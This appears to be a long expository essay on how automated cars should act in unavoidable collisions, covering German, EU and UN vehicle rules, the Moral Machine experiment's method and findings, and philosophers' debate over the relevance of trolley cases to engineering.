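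In July 2021 the German parliament turned part of this into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not further weight those lives by personal features.

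The statute therefore contains the substance of rule 7 and the first sentence of rule 9, but Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. The statute's wording does not settle whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. A manufacturer whose cars did so could cite the duty to reduce damage, while an opponent could cite the Basic Law and the 2006 judgment.

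### The European approval rules

Manufacturers in the European Union need official approval for each type of vehicle before they can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between hubs, or park themselves. The performance requirements in Annex II include a general duty to give the protection of human life the highest priority.

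Three points in the annex concern dilemma cases. Point 2.1.1.1 applies when there is "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", and forbids any weighting on the basis of "personal characteristics of humans". Because it requires only a risk of death, it covers cases like the street example as well as trolley cases. Point 2.1.1.2 forbids manufacturers to prioritize the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside it. This rules out the standing preference for the passenger that von Hugo of Mercedes-Benz defended. Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should take into account the vulnerability of the road users involved. This point uses "should" where the other two use "shall", which suggests a weaker duty.

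The consolidated version of 24 March 2026 keeps all three points unchanged. The amending act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), changes several definitions and parts of the assessment rules but not Annex II. It also adds an annex on automated valet parking, with stricter requirements than Annex II. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel. At such speeds lawmakers can require a car to stop in time, so the question of whom it should hit hardly arises.

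### Vulnerability without age

Points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.2 conflict because age affects how badly a collision injures someone. Suppose a car is certain to hit either a 25-year-old or a 75-year-old pedestrian, at the same speed, and the collision would seriously injure the younger with probability 0.4 and the older with probability 0.6 (invented figures). A least-harm planner that uses their ages hits the younger one. If it ignores their ages and uses an average of 0.5 for both, it rates the two collisions as equally harmful.

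Using age to predict injuries can have the same effect as weighting people by age, even if the designer says that the planner gives age no weight and merely predicts injuries accurately. Each person adds w × p to the total, where w is the weight on that person's injury and p is its probability. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 for the older pedestrian therefore has the same effect as leaving p at 0.4 and setting w to 1.5. Either way, the car hits the younger pedestrian because he is young, and he has much the same complaint as the helmeted motorcyclist.

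The wording of the regulation supports a narrower meaning of vulnerability. Elsewhere in Annex II, "vulnerable road users" means pedestrians, cyclists and similar groups. A system can therefore treat a person on foot as more fragile than a person in a car without estimating anybody's age, as Geisslinger and colleagues did. The distinction between how people travel and their physical characteristics is not always clear, however. The annex lists wheelchair users among the road users a system must detect, and using a wheelchair is both a way of getting about and, usually, a sign of someone's physical constitution.

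The ban on weighting applies only when a risk to one life or another has become unavoidable, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Before that point, a car may slow down outside a school or leave more room for someone with a walking frame. This delays its passenger by a few seconds and puts nobody else in danger.

Checking whether a manufacturer has obeyed the ban may be harder than interpreting it. An inspector can read a written cost formula and see whether it has a term for age. An end-to-end system, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision, has no such formula. Japan brought up the opacity of these systems in United Nations talks in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A model that learned from human drivers might treat children and adults differently even though no engineer programmed it to. The inspector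 would have to test for this, for instance by simulating the same emergency many times and changing only the pedestrian's apparent age.

### The United Nations texts, and animals as road users

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 still has to pass a six-month objection period. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027.

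The UN approach to unavoidable harm is much more general than the European one. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes a requirement that when the system cannot avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". That resembles the least-harm rule but does not settle how to compare a grave injury to one person with lighter injuries to three. None of the requirements Sidley quotes forbids weighting by personal features.

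The draft relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The UN rules also require a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. A standard based on overall safety may not catch unfair choices, because cars that always favoured younger people might injure no more people in total than cars that ignored age.

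In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in the UN texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the experts' response, which noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving because one annex lists their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a July meeting in Brussels. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of that meeting does not mention animals.

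The insect objection is easy to meet by limiting the definition to vertebrates or to animals above a certain size. A harder problem is that a duty to reduce risk to "other road users" would cover both people and animals, and the phrase itself does not give people priority. Germany's statute gives them priority in a separate clause. Countries that relied on the UN wording alone would need a similar clause if they wanted a car to hit a dog rather than a child.

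China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for driving automation in July 2025. They put human life and safety first, but they are guidance for research and development and do not set conditions for approving a vehicle. China's binding rules are separate, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

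Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The Act has no equivalent of the German clause on personal features. The EU regulation likewise defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable situation, but it also limits how the system may choose between people.

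### What the rules decide in the street example

In the street example, the car can brake straight towards the pedestrian (A), steer left towards the cyclist (B) or steer right into the wall (C). The main rules affect these options as follows:

| Rule | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting by personal features | Any choice based on the three people's traits | A, B and C |
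| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | B, if the cyclist counts as uninvolved | A and C |
| No priority for people inside the vehicle | Choosing A or B because the passenger counts for more | A, B and C on other grounds |
| Mitigate severity | Probably A, which has the highest total risk | B and C, depending on the measure |

The rule about people inside the vehicle has more effect than the table shows. Suppose the car multiplies its passenger's risk by k and then picks the action with the lowest total. The totals are 0.30 + 0.01k for braking, 0.25 + 0.02k for steering left and 0.02 + 0.22k for steering into the wall. When k is 1, the car chooses the wall. It steers left, towards the cyclist, once k exceeds 1.15, and it brakes straight once k exceeds 5. A fairly slight preference for the passenger, which point 2.1.1.2 forbids, is therefore enough to move the danger onto someone outside. The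 point does not forbid a k below 1, although the regulation also requires the system to minimise risks to the people in the vehicle.

The probabilities in the example are chances of serious injury, so they already reflect the protection that the passenger gets from a seat belt and a steel shell and that the pedestrian and the cyclist lack. A planner that treated the pedestrian's and the cyclist's vulnerability as a further reason to choose the wall would count the same fact twice.

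Of these rules, only the German Ethics Commission's protection of uninvolved people could exclude an option outright, and whether it does depends on what "sacrifice" means when the outcome is uncertain. If steering left gave the cyclist a risk of 0.01 and cut the pedestrian's from 0.30 to 0.05, hardly anyone would say that the car had sacrificed the cyclist, but many people would if the cyclist's risk were 0.20. The commission set no threshold, and a ban on adding any risk at all would prevent nearly every evasive manoeuvre in traffic. The pedestrian's conduct also matters, because someone who steps out against a red light has helped to create the danger. If the pedestrian is on a zebra crossing, they are uninvolved too, so braking straight also leaves an uninvolved person with a 0.30 risk.

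If the rule does exclude steering left, the car must still choose between braking and steering toward the wall. The permission to reduce injuries allows a designer to compare the total risks and choose the wall, but the ban on offsetting victims seems to forbid that comparison. Rule 8 doesn't settle the choice, because under it there is no standard answer. If the designers left this conflict unresolved, the car would probably just brake in its lane, and the pedestrian would bear almost all of the risk.

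## The case for asking the public, and the Moral Machine experiment

German and European law forbids cars to weigh people by age or gender, but mostly leaves open what a car should do when every path endangers someone. A research team centred on the MIT Media Lab thinks that neither engineers nor ethicists can answer that question alone. In 2016 the team, which included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, opened a website called the Moral Machine to find out what the public wanted. Earlier surveys by those three had found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers but would rather not buy one.

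### The argument from acceptance

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that automated cars will spread only if drivers are willing to switch to them and everyone else is willing to share the road with them. Even if ethicists agreed on the right rule for dilemma cases and engineers programmed it faultlessly, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the rule and kept driving themselves. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to know what the public thinks of them.

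They add that society should agree on the rules in advance, however rare dilemmas turn out to be. How often dilemmas occur is hard to estimate even for human drivers, because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one.

Awad and colleagues argue for consulting the public, but they write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) go further and say that policy experts should settle these trade-offs, not a referendum. The experts can use public opinion to break a tie when they cannot agree, and if they decide against the public, they will know what opposition to expect and what they will have to explain.

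*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an essay by the same team in Behavioral Scientist, finds an example of such a tie in the German commission's rule 9, where a statement on reducing injuries conflicts with one on offsetting victims. Public opinion might help a government choose between them, a role the essay calls "modest yet valuable". The essay also points out that the usual ways of consulting people have gaps. When an American agency invites comments on a draft regulation, few people without a stake in it are likely to hear about the invitation, and the draft may be too technical for them to follow.

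The 2020 article answers several objections to asking the public:

- People may be biased or ill-informed. The team accepts this, and leaves the decision to experts.
- It may be too early to regulate a technology that is still changing. The team replies that it is not too early to start collecting opinions, which could take years.
- People often act differently from how they say they would. The team replies that a car need not copy the reflexes of a frightened driver, so what matters is what people think best when they have time to consider it.
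- Talk of cars choosing victims may put people off the technology. The team looked for a link between people's attitudes and whether they had met such cases before, and also showed the cases to people for the first time. It found no evidence of harm either way.

The reply about reflexes is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from public acceptance. That acceptance depends on what people will buy, ride in and vote for, whereas the Moral Machine collected judgments only about what a car should do. The team members' earlier surveys had shown that the two can differ widely. Judgments from the website are better suited to breaking ties between experts, because that use depends on which rule people think is right.

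### How the website worked

Earlier surveys usually tested one or two factors at a time, such as the number of people at risk or their ages. Combining a dozen such factors produces millions of scenarios, far too many for an ordinary sample to cover, and comparing countries requires even more respondents. The team therefore built a "serious game" that people would want to play and share. The site opened in English on 23 June 2016, and the team added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017. By 20 December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

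Each decision is a trolley case about an automated car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it is certain to kill one group of one to five characters and spare another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The user sees a picture of each outcome, can open a written description, and chooses an outcome to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The site offered no way to stop safely, because the team wanted people to face a hard choice. It also had no button for tossing a coin or for ignoring who the characters were.

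The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The 20 possible characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, athletes, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

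A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve cover the six factors that concern the characters, two for each factor, and one is completely random. In a dilemma about age, the site puts the same number of characters on each side and matches them by gender, so that a boy faces a man or an elderly man. In a dilemma about numbers, it puts identical groups on both sides and then adds characters to one side.

The site then sets the other three factors at random. Staying on course can spare either group. There are three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and three settings for the crossing signals, including no signals. Each of the 1,421,927 combinations of characters therefore has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions, for a total of about 26 million dilemmas.

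Randomisation allows the team to separate the effects of the factors. If older characters had more often been crossing against the signal, users might have sacrificed them for breaking the law, and this would have looked like a preference for the young. When the site assigns the signals at random, lawbreaking is equally common among old and young characters, so it cannot explain a difference in how often users spare them.

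The team published its data, and other researchers have since built voting systems on them and given language models the same dilemmas.

### What a gap of 0.49 means

The team reports its main results as average marginal component effects. An average marginal component effect is the average change in the chance of being spared when one trait changes and the others vary at random. Let t stand for one combination of the other traits, and let P(t) be how often it occurs. The effect of being in the younger group is

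Σₜ [P(spared | younger, t) − P(spared | older, t)] × P(t).

For age, the result was 0.49, which is the younger group's chance of being spared minus the older group's. In every dilemma about age, the user spares exactly one of the two groups, so if the younger group's chance is p, the older group's is 1 − p, and the difference is 2p − 1. Setting this equal to 0.49 gives p = 0.745, so users spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these choices and the older group in about 25.5%.

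The following invented figures show how the averaging works when only one other factor varies, namely whether the car spares a group by staying on course or by swerving:

| | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|
| When staying on course would spare them | 77.5% | 28.5% |
| When swerving would spare them | 71.5% | 22.5% |

Each row has a gap of 49 percentage points between the younger and the older group, so the average effect of age is 0.49. In the same table, the effect of staying on course is 0.06, because users on average spare a group 53% of the time when staying on course would save it and 47% of the time when swerving would. Both effects match the published results, although the real data average over many more combinations.

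"Young" here means the younger of the two groups. Some dilemmas set children against adults, some adults against elderly people, and some children against elderly people, so 0.49 is an average over all three. It also doesn't show how far users agreed with one another. The effect would be about the same if three quarters of them always spared the young and the rest never did, or if all of them spared the young three times in four.

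### The nine preferences

Worldwide, users leaned one way on every factor. From the strongest preference to the weakest, the order was:

| Rank | More often spared | Less often spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | Pets |
| 2 | More characters | Fewer characters |
| 3 | The young | The elderly |
| 4 | Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally |
| 5 | People of higher status | People of lower status |
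| 6 | Fit people | Large people |
| 7 | Women | Men |
| 8 | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| 9 | Those spared if the car stays on course | Those spared if it swerves |

Awad and colleagues suggest that the top three preferences could serve as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least that policymakers should consider them. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German commission's ban on distinctions based on personal features. The team does not conclude that Germany should drop the ban, but it expects a strong backlash when a car that follows such a rule kills a child.

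Whether the car had to swerve is at the bottom of the table. Users gave it very little weight, although philosophers have written a great deal about the difference between killing people and letting them die. This is only weak evidence against the distinction, because a car that stays on course still runs people over and so resembles Foot's tram driver more than Thomson's bystander.

The order depends partly on how the site paired the groups. In the data behind the main results, dilemmas about age always set younger characters against older ones. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal weight to pairs of similar groups, such as children against children, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, because half the dilemmas would give users no difference to choose between. It would also increase the effects of legal crossing, being a pedestrian and staying on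 course. The age effect would fall to about 0.25, and lawfulness might well overtake it. The team had good reason to leave such pairs out, since it wanted to know what users do when ages differ. But "the third strongest preference" describes users' choices within this particular mix of dilemmas.

The team also compared how likely each character was to be spared with how likely an ordinary adult man or woman was. It used about a million choices from the completely random dilemmas in which one character stood alone on one side. Users spared the baby in the stroller most, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Doctors came next, then athletes and executives. Large people, the homeless person and the elderly ranked lower. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

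These differences are smaller than the gap for age. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an ordinary adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. One likely reason is that a lone character in a random dilemma often faces a larger group, and users usually spare the larger group whoever is in it.

### Who answered

In October 2016 the team added an optional survey for users to fill in after a session, and it analysed the choices of 492,921 people who gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. These characteristics made little difference to their choices. Men were slightly less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious people were slightly more inclined to spare humans over pets. No characteristic reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured women, for example, and older and younger users both favoured the young.

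The users were not a cross-section of the public. About 70% of those who took the survey were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. But if men and women made much the same choices, having too many men cannot distort the totals very much.

The team checked this for the United States by dividing respondents into 300 categories by age, gender, income and education, and weighting each category to match its share of the population in census data. Twenty categories had no respondents, but they covered less than 4% of the population. The weighting left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, apart from the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

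Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the survey recorded. It assumes that a 60-year-old woman who chose to play a game about car crashes thinks like other women of her age, income and education. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They made the full adjustment only for the United States, so the comparisons between countries still depend on who chose to visit the site.

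### Three groups of countries

The team used visitors' internet addresses to identify their countries. It kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and their samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. For each country it calculated all nine effects and expressed them relative to the average country. An algorithm then started with every country in its own group and repeatedly merged the groups whose preferences were most alike.

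This produced three large groups. The Western group contains North America and many European countries, with Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries forming smaller groups inside it. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists mainly of Latin American countries, plus France and some current and former French territories.

The groups differ in several ways:

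- Eastern countries have a much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status, and Southern countries have a much stronger one.
- Southern countries have a weaker preference for humans over pets, and strong preferences for women and for fit people.
- Western countries have a stronger preference for staying on course.
- All three groups favour pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, to about the same extent.

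Most of these are differences of degree. In the team's plots, the effect of age is between about 0.4 and 0.6 for most countries, which means that users there spared the younger group in roughly 70% to 80% of choices. People in Eastern countries did not prefer to save the old, though the relative scores alone could give that impression.

The labels are also approximate. The team compared a finer division into nine groups with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into cultural regions such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. If each group is labelled with its most common region, the label is correct for about 59% of the countries. Random grouping did far worse, but some of the team's groupings are still odd. Singapore is grouped with Germany and Norway, Vietnam with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Poland and Russia.

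Some of this may be chance. A hundred users who each finish one session answer only about 200 dilemmas about age, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.12. That is more than half the distance between 0.4 and 0.6, so the positions of the smallest countries are uncertain. Language does not seem to explain the pattern, because nearly the same groups appeared when the team used only choices made from the pictures, without the written descriptions.

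### What the national differences go with

The team then compared countries' preferences with their institutions, economies and cultures. It used a rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if two measures rank the countries in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| National measure | Moral Machine preference | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
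| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing lawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Sparing lawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States on all nine preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

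People in individualistic cultures are expected to look after themselves and their immediate families, while in collectivistic cultures relatives or other members of a group are expected to look after one another. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in individualistic countries have a stronger preference for saving more lives because their culture stresses the value of each individual, and that people in collectivistic countries have a weaker preference for saving the young because their culture stresses respect for older people. They think these differences may make universal rules harder to agree on, since policymakers arguably most need to consider preferences about number and age. The individualism scores come largely from surveys of IBM employees, so they are a rough measure of national culture.

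The correlations with the rule of law and income suggest that people are more forgiving of jaywalkers in countries where rules are weaker and often broken. The effect is small, with the preference for lawful pedestrians about 3.4 percentage points stronger in a country one standard deviation higher on the rule-of-law index. The 2020 article suggests that a car that disadvantaged jaywalkers might be acceptable in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. That suggestion goes beyond the data, because users in all five countries favoured lawful pedestrians and differed only in how strongly.

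The measure of women's health combines life expectancy with the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which is lower where parents abort or kill girls. Users in almost every country spared women more often than men, but the preference was stronger in countries that scored higher on this measure.

The team argues that these patterns support the data, despite the self-selected sample, because careless clicking would not correlate with measures that other researchers had collected for other purposes. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the answers are noise, but a weaker one to the suspicion that they are biased, because a biased sample can also produce correlations. The result for inequality is an example. One explanation is that people in unequal countries become used to treating rich and poor differently. But Awad and colleagues also mention that wealthier people may be over-represented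 among the site's users, especially in unequal countries. In that case, the correlation might partly reflect rich users sparing characters like themselves.

### Limits the team concedes

The team warns policymakers not to treat the results as "the final word on societal preferences". It thinks its sample is closer to internet users who are interested in driverless cars and might buy them early. That makes the data more relevant to sales than to what pedestrians will tolerate, since many of the people a car might hit have no interest in the technology. The Behavioral Scientist essay says that governments should run their own surveys with representative samples, and that engineers should not translate the website's results directly into code.

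The scenarios also assume that the car can determine with certainty who everyone is and who will die. A real car might have trouble telling a child from a short adult, let alone an executive from a homeless person, and it can only estimate the chance that someone will be hurt. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They also left out relationships between the user and the characters, such as marriage, because earlier work had found that these made little difference to moral judgments.

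Users also had to choose between people even if they thought the car should ignore those people's traits. Bigman and Gray let respondents choose to ignore traits in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, and most did so for gender, fitness and status.

The assumption of certainty is the main reason the results are hard to apply to the street example, in which a car can brake towards a pedestrian, steer towards a cyclist or hit a wall. Participants chose only between certain deaths, so their answers cannot show whether they would accept a 0.22 risk to a passenger in order to reduce a pedestrian's risk from 0.30 to 0.02. The three strongest preferences do not help either, because everyone involved is human, each option mainly endangers one person, and their ages are unknown. The preference for pedestrians over passengers favours hitting the wall, and the preference for staying on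 course favours braking, but these are the two weakest of the nine. None of the 20 characters was a cyclist.

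## The view that trolley cases mislead engineers

Every dilemma on the Moral Machine website involved a car with failed brakes and certain deaths. Some philosophers, lawyers and engineers think that cases like these have drawn attention away from the real problems of automated driving. In early 2015, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith complained in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* that journalists, regulators and academics kept asking him whom a car should kill. A working group he belonged to had briefly listed the trolley problem among the main barriers to automated vehicles. He thought it mattered more to decide how safe these cars must be before companies may sell them, since human drivers already kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

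De Freitas and colleagues go further in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, arguing that the cases are too contrived to be of practical use and that engineers and policymakers should disregard them. Himmelreich (2018) is more cautious in *Never Mind the Trolley*. He grants that philosophers have used trolley cases fruitfully to find moral principles, and objects only to treating them as a model of the choices that cars face. Keeling answers most of these criticisms but concedes an important point.

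### Whether a car can be trapped and still have a choice

In a trolley case, the car cannot avoid a collision but can still choose whom to hit. Himmelreich doubts that both conditions often hold at once. If the car's systems fail completely, it cannot choose anything, and he assumes that when one part fails, others are likely to fail too.

Suppose instead that the car works perfectly and a pedestrian appears in front of it. At low speed, it may have time to choose between hitting the pedestrian and hitting a wall, but then the harms are unequal, because the pedestrian might die while the passenger might only be injured. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control left to choose.

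People from the industry argue more simply that a well-designed car stays out of such situations. Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, quotes David Margines of the robotaxi company Waymo, who points out that software does not speed, get tired or drink, and so prevents many problems before they occur. David Twohig, who has also worked for Waymo, went further in August 2026. He called the trolley problem a myth, because in theory an automated car could never get into a position where it cannot prevent the accident. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, from the French car website Caradisiac, reports his claim but questions it.

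The street example shows how much prevention can do. At 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in the 12 m between it and the pedestrian. At 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s, the same car covers 2.22 m in the 0.2 s before it reacts, and then needs another

11.11² / 16 ≈ 7.7 m

to stop. That makes about 9.9 m, so the car stops 2 m short of the pedestrian and the dilemma disappears. Lower speed also makes the remaining crashes milder. If the pedestrian steps out only 8 m ahead, a car that was doing 50 km/h hits them at about 38 km/h, and a car that was doing 40 km/h hits them at about 20 km/h.

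Twohig's claim is still too strong. If someone steps out from behind a parked van 3 m ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is going slower than about 20 km/h. Other drivers can also create the danger. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* quotes a case in which a lorry suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for an automated car with five passengers. Driving slowly would make that crash less violent but would not prevent it.

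Nor does a car at 50 km/h lack all control. In the street example, it has about 0.66 s between reacting and reaching the pedestrian if it does not brake. Tyres that can slow a car at 8 m/s² can also push it sideways at up to roughly that rate, which would move it by at most

½ × 8 × 0.66² ≈ 1.7 m.

The real figure would be lower, because steering takes time to have an effect. But even a metre can change whom the car hits, or how squarely.

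Himmelreich's slow car faces a dilemma case because it must choose between risking a pedestrian's death and risking a passenger's injury. The street example is much the same. His argument is therefore strong against trolley cases with equal and certain harms, but weak against dilemma cases in general. It does not depend on dilemma cases being rare, which is a question to settle with crash records. He notes that even rare situations will occur over enough driving, and that designers have to program the car to do something in them.

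Keeling argues that trolley cases can be relevant even if cars never meet one, because a case need not happen to teach us something. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that gas particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No real gas is like this, but the law accurately describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. In the same way, a trolley case removes most of the details of a real crash so that we can see whether one feature, such as the difference between killing someone and letting him die, affects what is permissible. Keeling therefore thinks it is a mistake to criticise trolley cases for not helping cars avoid harm, since that is not their purpose.

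The comparison is weak in one respect: physicists can measure a real gas to find the pressures at which the law stops being accurate, but we have only further moral judgment to tell us whether a feature that matters in a trolley case matters as much on a real road. Still, Keeling claims only that it is reasonable to hope that the lessons carry over, and that is enough to answer the argument that trolley cases are irrelevant because they never happen.

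### Risk and responsibility

In a 2016 article, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that deciding how a self-driving car should behave differs from deciding what to do in a trolley case. The bystander at the switch decides alone, on the spot, knowing what will happen, and nobody asks whether he is legally liable. Many people decide in advance how a car will behave, without knowing what will happen, and some of them may be held responsible for the result. Nyholm and Smids call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts.

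*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that trolley cases leave out the law. Philosophers can ask whether it is right to push a man with a huge backpack in front of a runaway trolley without considering the criminal charges that would follow, but a company that runs cars in San Francisco or Guangzhou has to take such charges into account.

Basl and Behrends reply that thought experiments can include these things. One could describe a switch that has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or specify what the law will do to the person who pulls it, and ask whether the verdict changes. Keeling adds that we can learn something true from a trolley case even if it leaves out other things that matter. If it matters morally whether a car kills someone or lets him die, it still matters in a crash where fault matters too.

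That reply assumes that each feature matters just as much when other features are present, which may be false. Many people would steer towards one person to save five, but would hesitate if the five had run onto a motorway for a bet and the one was standing on the verge. In that case, fault changes how much the numbers count. This gives designers a reason to test their principles on cases that include responsibility, as Basl and Behrends suggest, but it does not give them a reason to stop using imagined cases.

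The objection about risk is harder to answer. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) explains how a car might plan under uncertainty using a partially observable Markov decision process. This model contains a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions. The car never knows which state it is in, because its sensors have a limited range and objects block their view, so it assigns a probability to each state. These probabilities make up its belief. After each action, the car makes a new observation, updates its belief and chooses again.

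A policy is a rule that gives an action for each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over time. To show why the total matters, Roff describes being tired while she has a paper to finish. Taking a nap would be rewarding now, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early would give her more sleep overall.

A trolley case, by contrast, contains a single decision with known results. It leaves out options that a real car may have, such as braking for a fraction of a second to see whether the pedestrian jumps back, and steering only if they do not. Roff is right that this makes trolley cases a poor description of how cars work.

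But somebody has to define the reward for a planner of this kind. In the model of risky decisions that Keeling uses, the car needs probabilities and values for the possible outcomes, and trolley cases help only with the values. In the street example, steering into the wall has the lowest total risk, 0.24, but only if an injury to the passenger counts the same as an injury to the cyclist, and better sensors could not show whether it should.

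Roff similarly writes that the mathematics cannot help unless we already know the right answer, and she wants people to examine the values that engineers build into these systems. Keeling could agree with nearly all of that, since he regards trolley cases as one way to examine such values. Roff also doubts that trolley cases can settle anything, because philosophers still disagree about them, and Keeling's reply does not resolve that doubt.

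Part of the objection about risk also holds. Keeling's separation of values from probabilities works well if the car should maximise expected value. But the least-harm rule and maximin disagree about how to share risk, and a case in which every outcome is certain cannot test that disagreement.

Prohibitions such as "never kill a bystander" raise a similar difficulty. The rule is clear when the deaths are certain, but almost every manoeuvre on a road has some tiny chance of killing a bystander, so somebody has to decide how large the chance must be before the rule applies. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that no principle to emerge from four decades of trolley problems could handle ordinary risk. Variants such as a switch that works 80% of the time may help, but they are not strictly trolley cases.

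### Systems that learn how to drive

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suggest the car follows an explicit principle, such as "save the greater number", which engineers call a top-down approach. Engineers build many systems from the bottom up instead, using neural networks that learn behaviour from examples, and it can be hard to explain why such a network did what it did.

Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs on trolley-like situations before it behaved as intended. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a small drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to fly indoors. Engineers could not train a car that way on real people. They could use simulations, but they would first have to decide which outcome to reward.

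Basl and Behrends base their own case on the choice of training data. They imagine two programmers working on a car. One wants to devote much of the data to unavoidable accidents because it is so important that the car behaves well in them. The other replies that such accidents are rare, and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or even cause more accidents.

The second programmer could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that training cars on dilemma cases cuts the deaths in those cases from 10 a year to 6 across a fleet, but makes ordinary driving slightly worse, which raises all other deaths from 1,000 to 1,010. There are then six more deaths a year overall. If both programmers want to save as many lives as possible, they should leave the dilemma cases out of the training data, even if a car then sometimes hits five people where it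 could have hit one.

Basl and Behrends allow that trolley cases can be useful. A trolley case may support the principle that we should save the most lives, and programmers then apply that principle to the whole design. Basl and Behrends object to copying the verdict from the imagined case directly into the car's programming.

Some writers have proposed collision-optimisation algorithms, which take a description of a trolley case and return the actions that the car may perform. Keeling gives Leben's maximin algorithm as an example. He concedes that Himmelreich's objection is decisive against this use of trolley cases, because a car would lack the information that such an algorithm needs and because explicit rules do not fit the way engineers build cars.

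He defends a different use of trolley cases, based on the distinction between a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action is right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian can believe that actions are right because of their good consequences and still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating consequences each time. Likewise, philosophers can use trolley cases to work out what matters in a crash, and engineers can take that into account when designing a car without programming it to reason through trolley cases.

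Keeling's example is the Principle of Permissible Harm, which the philosopher Frances Kamm developed from many imagined cases. Roughly, an event that kills one person may be justified if it is itself the rescue of more people, but not if it is only a means to their rescue. Turning a trolley away from five people saves them directly, even though it kills someone on the other track, whereas pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley uses him as a means to save them.

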